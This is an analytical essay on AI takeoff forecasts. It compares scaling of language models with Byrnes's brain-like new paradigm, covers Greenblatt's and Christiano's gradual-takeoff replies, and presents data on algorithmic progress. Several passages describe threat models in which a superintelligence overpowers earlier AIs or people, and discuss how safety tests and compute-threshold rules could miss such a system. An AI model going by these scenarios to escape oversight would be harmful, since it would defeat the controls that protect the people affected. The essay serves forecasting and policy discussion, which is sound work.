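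Amodei maintains that pretraining still yields gains, and some forecasters take Anthropic's Mythos models as evidence that making the pretrained network bigger still helps. Broad knowledge and fluent conversation come mostly from pretraining. Reinforcement learning contributes more to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Outsiders can't say precisely how much each stage contributes, because the companies don't publish it and because each stage builds on the one before. For example, reinforcement learning can make correct proofs more common only if the pretrained model sometimes writes one.

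Gradient descent is involved in all three, though in different ways. In pretraining it reduces the prediction error directly. Reinforcement learning looks like a harder case, because a test that a program either passes or fails has no slope. Suppose a model tries a maths problem four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. For each attempt, backpropagation computes how every parameter affects the probability of the text that the model wrote. The optimiser weights these slopes by the rewards and adds them up:

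change in parameters ∝ Σ (reward − average reward) × slope of log(probability of the attempt)

The weighting resembles the evolution strategy in the earlier two-parameter example, except that the randomness is in the answers instead of the parameters, and backpropagation computes exactly how each parameter affects each answer.

A model can use extra computation at answer time to write a longer chain of reasoning, or to produce several answers and pick one. This doesn't change its parameters. Gradient descent has already trained the model to make good use of the extra steps.

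All this counts as one method in the sense that nobody had to replace gradient descent to get the abilities described above. The critics have a better case about forecasting, because a scaling law for prediction error doesn't show how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. Patel pointed out to Amodei that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known. Amodei answered that companies see the same kind of regularity there. Scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

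That makes the recent pace hard to extrapolate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a METR update from early 2026, reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It links the faster pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow much faster than the total. If this explanation is right, the slowdown should come soon, because the later training stages already rival pretraining in compute.

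Supporters of scaling included reinforcement learning in their thinking from early on. In a 2020 essay, Branwen imagined a much larger pretrained model as the backbone of a planning agent, trained on thousands of tasks such as programming. Amodei says he wrote a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients: the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, numerical stability, and a goal that still works at enormous scale. He counts both text prediction and reinforcement learning as suitable goals.

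But Branwen's argument about prediction doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. Human writing reflects nearly everything people think about, so a model that predicts it well has to learn a little of everything, whereas a model trained on checkable tasks has to learn only what passes the checks. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better as companies move from maths contests to a wide range of tasks. He compares this to the change from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, to GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web and did much better. He also says that skills already transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, though METR's November results suggest that the transfer is far from complete.

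### What the record does not show

None of these achievements is a long project that an AI chose, planned and managed by itself. The closest may be an example from Genewein and colleagues, in which AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. But the original program specified exactly what the new one should do. METR's test tasks are also self-contained and cleaner than most real work.

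Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference by comparing extrapolations from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he finds that the gap is widening. This is evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of a real job. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do in a few years, since OpenAI's internal figure was also rising, though more slowly.

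Learning on the job is another gap. Patel told Amodei that he still hires people for tasks that involve only reading and writing text, because he can't help a model improve at them over several months as he can with an employee. Amodei replied that a model can read a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and that programming models learn what they need by reading the existing code. This approach works best when the necessary information is already written down. Branwen predicted in a follow-up that lasting learning would come naturally once companies kept training their models on new experience, but he later added that nobody uses this in practice yet.

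A takeoff hasn't happened either. The closest thing to one is faster research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates models there are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Amodei expects a "soft takeoff", with smooth but steep exponential growth. He thinks existing methods may be enough, so he belongs in the same row of the earlier table as Branwen's story, but on the gradual side.

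### How likely supporters think it is

In a 2025 reply to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 65% chance that language models essentially scale to the full automation of AI research, assuming that human-level AI arrives before 2035. He counted reinforcement learning on top of a language model as part of the same approach. He gave only about a 30% chance to superintelligence coming mainly from scaled-up language models, and said he was even more confused about that question. His view was not very settled, although he found it hard to imagine the 65% rising above 90% or falling below 30%.

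Greenblatt's two figures together imply a 46% chance (30/65) that language models would reach superintelligence once they had automated research. This assumes that both figures rest on the same assumption about dates, and that language models would have to automate research before reaching superintelligence. It is more likely, on these figures, that another method would take over between those two points, and language models would by then be doing the research that produced it.

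Genewein and colleagues offer a reason to put a higher chance on scaled-up current models reaching superintelligence. Even if no single system ever exceeded human level, millions or billions of copies running much faster than people would be hard to describe as anything but superintelligent. They therefore think the central question is how long compute can keep growing. But they note that for some kinds of problem, more compute barely helps without a better way to search for the answer. They also cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, though models may be able to generate good training data of their own.

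Amodei's figures from February 2026 are more recent and more confident. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and roughly even odds within one to three. His remaining technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He expects researchers to keep adding to present methods, and gave a good chance that they would solve learning on the job within a year or two, so his figures aren't quite estimates that present methods are enough. On whether they are enough without additions, he said only that pretraining, reinforcement learning and what a model learns from its context "may just be enough". He also has a financial interest, because he runs a company that sells such models.

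Another participant in Greenblatt's discussion argued that if language models have not fully automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, that would be strong evidence that further progress needs a new paradigm. Companies can't keep increasing compute at the present rate much beyond 2030 without building new chip factories, and easily available text will be running out at about the same time.

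## The view that a different learning algorithm is needed and would bring a sharper takeoff

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies how the brain learns, believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever companies add to them. *Foom & Doom 1* assumes this without arguing for it and focuses on the learning algorithm he expects to replace language models. Byrnes said in 2026 that he had never published his full case for this belief and had no plans to.

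### The cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the small human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees split. Yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". He thinks language models lack this core and that companies compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

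Nobody knows how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its six layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, someone could use it to write a program that learned to see, talk, do science and run companies. Existing simulations are toy models. So at least one very powerful learning algorithm exists, the cortex's, that engineers can't yet build.

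Byrnes expects the new AI to be general enough to learn to control robots without people or AI first having to develop good control software. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, using an ordinary brain, and he thinks the new AI would do the same. Economists, by contrast, tend to assume that people will have to develop the software, while those who expect language models to take over research assume that AI will develop it.

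The brain proves that a learner can become an engineer without first reading most of the internet, but it is less certain that AI developers lack the brain's algorithm. One reader of the essay cited Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader pointed out that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as transformers, and none does much better. This suggests that scale matters more than design. If so, the cortex may use an algorithm similar to those companies already use, and the case for an undiscovered algorithm is much weaker.

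### Why the new method would stay obscure until late

According to Byrnes, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This gives them impressive abilities early, but he expects it to stop helping at about the limit of what people already know. Brains learn differently. A person who hears an unfamiliar phrase might ask what it means, whereas a language model trained on the phrase becomes more likely to produce it in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will even invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but a language model trained on text without any grammar would not.

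In the 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes disputes the obvious objection that companies now use reinforcement learning on a huge scale. A model learns something from every token of text it imitates, while a reinforcement learning attempt of 10,000 tokens that is graded only as pass or fail provides at most one bit of information. One reader concluded from the post that models get their reasoning strategies from imitation, and that reinforcement learning may mostly make them better at judging when to use each one.

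A system that learns without imitation would have to learn everything from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. To attract attention or money, such a system would have to do something that language models can't, and by then it would already be using language and doing serious intellectual work. Byrnes can think of no obstacle that would let it get that far but keep it from reaching superintelligence. Most of its progress would therefore happen while the method still looked like a minor research topic. He compares this stage to probabilistic programming, a technique that wins on a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but otherwise gets little notice.

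This means better language models make the takeoff look sharper, because they raise the standard a rival algorithm has to meet before anyone cares about it. The models of late 2026 set a much higher standard than the ones available when Byrnes wrote the essay.

He also sees no reason for the new AI to stop at human level. Developers could give it more neurons than a brain has, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in status, copy it, and merge what the copies learn.

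### Byrnes's numbers

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, by his reading |
| Clock time for the same step | 0 to 2 years | |
| Hardware to train a human-level system | About one gaming GPU (a graphics chip for home computers) | Giant data centres for leading language models |
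| Training compute | 1,000 times less than GPT-4, so about 2 × 10²² operations | 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 |
| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks | Decades for a human to grow up and learn a profession |

The zero in the first two rows stands for a single training run that passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. Byrnes uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that can work things out far better than people can, though it might not know much about a given subject at first. For example, it might need to read about cryptocurrency for a day before it understood the subject better than any expert.

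He presents these figures as guesses, and he bases the compute figure on his opinions about what the brain computes. The compute figure is at least consistent with his training time. He thinks a run might take many months on a single gaming GPU, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Ten H100s can do about 10¹⁶ operations a second at their theoretical peak, so 2 × 10²² operations would take about 23 days, and perhaps twice that in practice.

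Another participant in the discussion estimated that the computation in a human lifetime is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and that this much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025. Thousands of organisations could afford that, so Byrnes's conclusion that a great many groups could train such a system would hold even if his figure were 15 times too low. It might not hold if one reader is right that brains depend on moving data between an enormous number of connections, which a count of arithmetic operations misses. The reader estimated that matching one brain would take 5,000 GPUs, but the estimate came from OpenAI's o3 model and the reader hadn't finished checking it.

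### A fast takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes explains the speed with a formula from Bostrom's 2014 book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. A takeoff can be fast because the effort is enormous or because the task is easy.

Suppose we measure effort in researchers' time. If an obscure method is 30 person-years from superintelligence, 15 researchers would get there in two years with no help from the AI. If the same step takes 2 million person-years for language models, 2,000 researchers working at a constant pace would need 1,000 years. To do it in one year, the effort would have to grow a thousandfold. Only AIs doing research could supply that much labour, so a fast takeoff requires a feedback loop in *AI 2027* but not in Byrnes's account.

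He accepts that the new AI could also improve itself, which would shorten the last part of the process. But he thinks an AI that is excellent at AI research would already be excellent at everything else, so the critical period would be over by then.

The formula is only as reliable as its estimate of 30 person-years. If the true figure were 3,000, the same 15 researchers would need 200 years, and a fast takeoff would again depend on a rush of investment or on AI labour. Most objections to Byrnes are reasons to think the estimate is too low.

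### Objections and replies

Greenblatt's main objection is that new technologies don't arrive in their finished form. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will train a less efficient precursor on a much bigger cluster, and that this system will already automate large parts of AI research. Companies may also combine early versions with language models, which would bring the new method in gradually. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick development. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took years of research to develop them.

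Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if something held the new method back after it had become impressive, through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that would be. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would become useful once people understood the brain in outline.

Greenblatt suggests that the missing cause is efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while. Byrnes added in July 2026 that efficiency gains of this kind come from features of language models that a brain-like system wouldn't share. On the lifetime estimate above, 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 15 times GPT-4's training compute, which the largest companies might well be able to afford.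 It's unclear whether any of them would spend that much on a method that still looked irrelevant, but OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3 shows that companies sometimes make such bets.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about training a brain-like system by imitation. Greenblatt doubts that such a system would have to do without imitation, even if brains use little of it. He thinks developers could use 10²⁶ operations to train one to imitate the best human data, which would make it useful earlier, while it was still fairly weak. Byrnes thinks this would do harm. In his example, a module that made Alice repeat whatever she heard Bob say would get in the way of her understanding him. Predicting what Bob would say does help her, but Byrnes counts that as a different kind of learning. He expects a system trained partly by imitation to do no better than a language model.

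Greenblatt answered that the label doesn't matter. People do learn from other people's examples, and a machine could learn from far more of them. Byrnes had also compared language models to the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt noted that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and a new method using vast computing resources would then overtake the best people over a year or two. That is much closer to his own forecast than to a superintelligence in a basement. Greenblatt has the stronger argument here, because Byrnes's position fails if any use of human data helps.

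Another reader argued from evolution that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once, so it must have built the brain's algorithm from parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, engineers who had found 12 might have an AGI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and each of the remaining eight could be hard to find. The reader conceded that one part might provide most of the benefit.

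Byrnes accepts that a partial version would work to some degree. His claim concerns only what happens after the method can do impressive things that language models can't, and he thinks reaching that point requires nearly all the parts. A third participant added that engineers needn't find the parts in evolution's order. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. These replies show that a late jump is possible, but not that the hard parts come before the threshold and the easy ones after it, as the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years requires.

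Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The estimate assumes that no larger and better-funded group has built powerful AI first, and that other groups aren't deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of government rules. He said he would go slightly higher in a real forecast, out of respect for people who find the scenario more likely.

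Greenblatt's 3% covers a narrower claim than Byrnes being broadly right. A team with ten H100s that took six months would fit Byrnes's account perfectly but wouldn't count toward the 3%. Greenblatt gave higher odds to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute. He put the chance at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence.

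Greenblatt also thinks that the evidence has moved against the small-team scenario. People who expected gradual progress predicted massive investment in AI before human-level systems arrived, and that investment came. He treats this as evidence of about two to one against the small-team scenario, which he says is not a large update. Someone who had been 90% sure of the scenario should then be about 82% sure, and someone at 50% should drop to 33%.

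Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* examines how new the paradigm would have to be. It arranges the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Its implications depend on how recently its branch split from that of today's chatbots. If the split comes after 2017, existing data centres and know-how will carry over, and large companies will probably build human-level AI first. Byrnes's scenario needs a much earlier split, and a learner so different from related systems that we can't infer its compute needs from theirs.

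### The Riemann hypothesis as an example

Christiano and others have argued that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He adds that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

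On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks that confirmed all of it the next day, including one by a second, independently written checker.

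Byrnes's example is no longer an open problem, but his reply to Christiano still works. The problem stayed open for 167 years despite its fame and, later, the money on offer, so strong incentives don't guarantee an early discovery. If anything, the example is better now, because we know that a proof existed.

It is less clear that the hidden idea was simple. Rubinstein also reports that five days after the release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter. But human-readable versions remain incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the proof of a necessary arithmetic bound. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson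 writes that he expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. So far, the discovery seems to have begun as an enormous construction and become simpler afterwards. A learning algorithm that arrived in the same way would probably need a large budget at first, as Greenblatt expects.

The proof is a bigger problem for another part of Byrnes's argument, his expectation that imitation would run out at about the limit of existing human knowledge. A language model helped to prove something that no person had been able to prove. According to Alpöge, he chose the line of attack and Claude far outpaced him near the end. Hidden ideas may also be found sooner now that such models can join the search. However, proofs are unusually well suited to this kind of search because a computer can confirm every step. Nobody can specify in advance exactly what a better learning algorithm must satisfy,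 although experiments can show whether a candidate learns well.

There was also some warning, since AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis earlier in the autumn. According to Aaronson, this weaker form already had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory. The full proof came within months, which fits the view that weaker versions come first but also shows that the full versions may follow quickly.

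Byrnes's latest statements predate the proof. In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used for language models in 2023. He wrote that language models might keep improving at some things while always staying bad at others that matter more, just as chess programs keep getting stronger but will never take over the world. His definition of a language model includes further reinforcement learning, so more of it wouldn't change his forecast. He accepts that language models might take over the world without ever becoming a proper superintelligence, though he would bet against it.

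This version of his view is compatible with the Riemann proof and with almost any other success on a well-defined problem, which makes it harder to test. But his test of building a billion-dollar business without human help is still clear, and no language model has passed it.

### Critics who want a new method but predict no sharp takeoff

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has spent decades arguing for designs loosely inspired by the brain. The news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the exact position of each leaf on a tree in the wind. A JEPA model compresses what it sees into a more abstract description that omits unnecessary detail, such as the leaves, and makes its predictions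 at that level. In theory, this could let it learn more effectively than even the largest language model.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means human-level AI has arrived. He points out that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on a mathematical library of more than two million lines that people had built over years and that has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way".

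Marcus's point about checkable problems is good, and it agrees with METR's finding that models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. His objection to the proof's length is weaker. He gives the length as 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. The much shorter version appeared three days after Marcus wrote.

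Neither man predicts a sharp takeoff, and their doubts about language models don't commit them to one. Byrnes predicts one because he also assumes that the missing piece is small, that it needs little compute, and that a partial version has no important uses. Someone who thinks intelligence needs several new components, each taking a long time to develop, can agree with him about language models and still expect decades of gradual progress. The title of Transformer's article also mentions billions in bets on new methods. Groups with that much money can run early versions on large clusters and have investors to impress, so their work is unlikely to stay obscure until the last moment.

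None of these three positions gives a reason to bring back HQU's evolutionary search. JEPA models are trained by gradient descent. Byrnes's new paradigm might be too, since he jokes about slowing down the decisive training run by having one person do the gradient descent on an abacus. All three positions call for changing what a system learns and how it uses experience, which a different optimiser wouldn't necessarily do.

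### Warning time and rules for data centres

If Byrnes is right, developers might have up to two years between the first impressive result and superintelligence, and outsiders might have no time. He expects no public release along the way, because developers of a cheap method wouldn't need early revenue to pay for chips, and their engineers would do better to improve the current version than to prepare it for customers. Even the company itself might make little use of it. The superintelligence would appear in a world much like the present one, apart from better chips and more widespread language models.

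Safety tests would also give less warning. Testers can measure what a model with frozen parameters can do and expect the result to hold, but a system that keeps learning might fail a test one week and work out the answer the next. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to prepare now, while the method still looks irrelevant, and thinks they can start by studying the brain.

A leading group could choose to go slowly, but only if it kept the algorithm secret and was well ahead of everyone else. Byrnes thinks this might realistically gain some months. But secrecy would prevent public assessments of the risk and most outside safety research, while publication would let many other groups build the same thing.

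A slower sequence of systems might help if the earlier ones made the world harder to take over. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI could use up the opportunities that a dangerous one would otherwise exploit, such as insecure computers or unclaimed profits. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because an AI's opportunities depend on its ability. A world with nothing left for a mediocre AI to exploit could still offer plenty to a superintelligence. Even if the takeoff happened in three or five steps instead of one, he expects at least one step to be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything that came before it.

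Rules for large data centres are based on the assumption that dangerous training runs are enormous. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Byrnes's figure is 1/500 of that threshold. Even 32 H100s, the upper limit in Greenblatt's 3% scenario, would fit into four standard servers. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such runs would also catch a huge number of harmless projects.

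Byrnes thinks it helps only marginally for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what they run. He worries about researchers who try out small models and post papers and code online, and he thinks regulation of that work is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also fears that campaigns against language models help researchers who are trying to replace those models, since they can present their own work as the safer choice.

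On Greenblatt's account, the same rules would be much more useful. If the first dangerous version of a new method needs a huge cluster, and a version that needs far less compute follows more than a year later, inspectors at large data centres could spot the first version in advance. They would need to check each run's purpose as well as its size, because a rule written only for language models would not cover the new method. Their advantage would last until the method needed little enough compute to run elsewhere.

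## The view that progress is gradual whatever the method

Greenblatt's main objection to Byrnes, that a weaker and more expensive version of any powerful method will come first, is older than today's language models. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make, so someone will build an AI slightly below human level before anyone builds a human-level one. He added that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power. The incredibly intelligent AI would then arrive in a world that earlier AIs had already changed. The argument isn't specific to any training method, so if it is sound, it applies to gradient descent, evolutionary search and an algorithm copied from the cortex.

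Christiano makes this view testable by predicting a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He also predicts an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, which means a period of about 9% annual growth before any period of about 41%. He describes the fast view as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

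Gradual progress in this sense can still be quick. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Greenblatt expects a takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance that it lasts a decade.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have precursors but denied that they will have a proportionate effect on the world. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was an almost identical pile of material an hour before its chain reaction started, but it produced no useful power. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may likewise have far less than 95% of the impact. His main example is the chimpanzee, which shares at least 95% of the human brain's design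 but has come nowhere near 10% of the way to the Moon.

Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in his essay, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the kind of usefulness people look for in technology, so a small change in the brain could bring a huge change in usefulness. Developers, by contrast, will try to make every version of an AI useful, which should smooth out progress. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that a small change in brain design can unlock very general ability. Developers may want a smoother route, but that doesn't guarantee one exists.

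Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by economic output. By 2021 people could design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining time went on procedures that better design wouldn't shorten. He therefore expects output to grow at about its usual rate until an AI kills everyone. His objection points to a real weakness in this measure, because if abilities improved smoothly but superintelligence arrived within a few years, weaker AI might not have time to spread through the economy, and the takeoff would count as fast. Economic output is a better measure of how much economic warning people get than of whether a new method causes a jump in ability.

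### Transformers and the condition for a jump

The change from recurrent networks to transformers is the best recent example of one method replacing another. A recurrent network reads text in order and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can directly access any earlier part of the text. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTMs predicted the early parts of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later parts less well.

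Branwen and Christiano argued in 2021 about what this meant for takeoff. Branwen thought that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen little benefit and given up on scaling. The field would have stayed with models of under 100 million parameters, while unused computing power accumulated that someone with a better design could later use. Christiano answered that nobody can observe what would have happened. Researchers had already combined LSTMs with attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier input, so the answer depends heavily on which discoveries one assumes were never made. Another participant remembered Branwen saying that most differences between designs disappear at large scale after minor fixes, which would have put him on Christiano's side.

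Christiano said he would change his mind and expect a hard takeoff if existing methods stalled at far less compute than AI developers were using, and a new method then gained more than a factor of ten. His example was a stall at 10²⁵ operations when researchers had 10³⁰. He didn't think transformers fit this pattern, because LSTMs ran into trouble at about the scale people were using at the time.

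The table below shows why the stall matters so much. It compares ordinary progress with a hypothetical new method that needs a tenth of the compute the old one does and doesn't stall. The new method's results are given as the compute the old method would have needed to match them if it had kept improving. Ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by ten each year, following a rough estimate by Genewein and colleagues.

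| Old method stalls at | Compute available | New method's equivalent | Jump | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stall | 10³⁰ | 10³¹ | 10 times | 1 |
| 10²⁹ | 10³⁰ | 10³¹ | 100 times | 2 |
| 10²⁵ | 10³⁰ | 10³¹ | 1,000,000 times | 6 |

In the last row, the stall accounts for a factor of 100,000 and the new method's efficiency for only ten. But it is hard to see why anyone would have so much unused compute. Training with 10³⁰ operations would take about 50,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, and no company would build that many chips for a method that stopped improving at 10²⁵. The chips would have to exist for some other reason, such as serving customers. Christiano also considered whether AI research might use only a small share of the world's compute until a modest improvement triggers a rush to scale up. He thought this unlikely near human-level AI, because most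 of the feasible scaling would already have happened.

A method that improves gradually with more compute can still improve very fast in real time. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, went from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat better than the best. Greenblatt warns that comparisons within a single run can exaggerate the speed. He estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman level at Go takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers would need 1.5 to 2.5 years to get that much more, but they wouldn't have to wait if they already had the chips.

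### Where past algorithmic gains came from

If most gains come from many small improvements, a new method should take years to mature, as Greenblatt expects. A few large changes would leave more room for a jump. Anson Ho and colleagues tried to measure the total in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using data on past models. They estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The transformer contributed only a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' worth of progress. (Gains from different improvements multiply, so shares have to be calculated from logarithms. A factor of seven is about 20% of the total on that scale.)

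Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models and reached a very different conclusion about the transformer. They removed later improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the change from an LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together produced a factor of only 7.9. The improvements overlap, so counting each breakthrough separately overstates progress.

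The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach an easy target, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers, and to reach a harder one they needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is the 2023 level on the trend for notable models but far less than GPT-4 used, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
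|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The second change corrected Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation to put most extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow together. Both large changes help more at greater scale, and together they account for 88% of the total. With only 10¹⁶ operations of compute, all algorithmic progress over the period might amount to a factor of just 20, which is less than the gain from better hardware.

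Suppose a new method is 8 times as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁶ operations, and the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² operations, it is 8 × 2⁶ = 512 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, compute would take about ten years to grow from 10¹⁶ to 10²² operations, so the advantage would build up gradually. A company that could already use 10²² operations when it first tried the method would get the whole advantage at once. But it might overlook the method at first, because small tests would show a much smaller advantage.

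These experiments were very small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 figures therefore depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have made LSTMs scale better. Their total is also smaller than Ho's by a factor of 6.5. The factor of 352 seems unreliable, though the finding that one or two changes mattered far more than the rest seems fairly solid.

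The study also raises doubts about what a steady rate of algorithmic progress means. If companies trained ever larger transformers of one fixed design, their efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Some of the smooth progress in past estimates may therefore come from a single discovery whose benefit grew with training budgets. The research organisation Forethought, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, treats this as weak evidence against using the past to predict how much algorithms will improve.

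DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers had limited access to the best chips, is a more recent case. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Even here, the innovations that helped most work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

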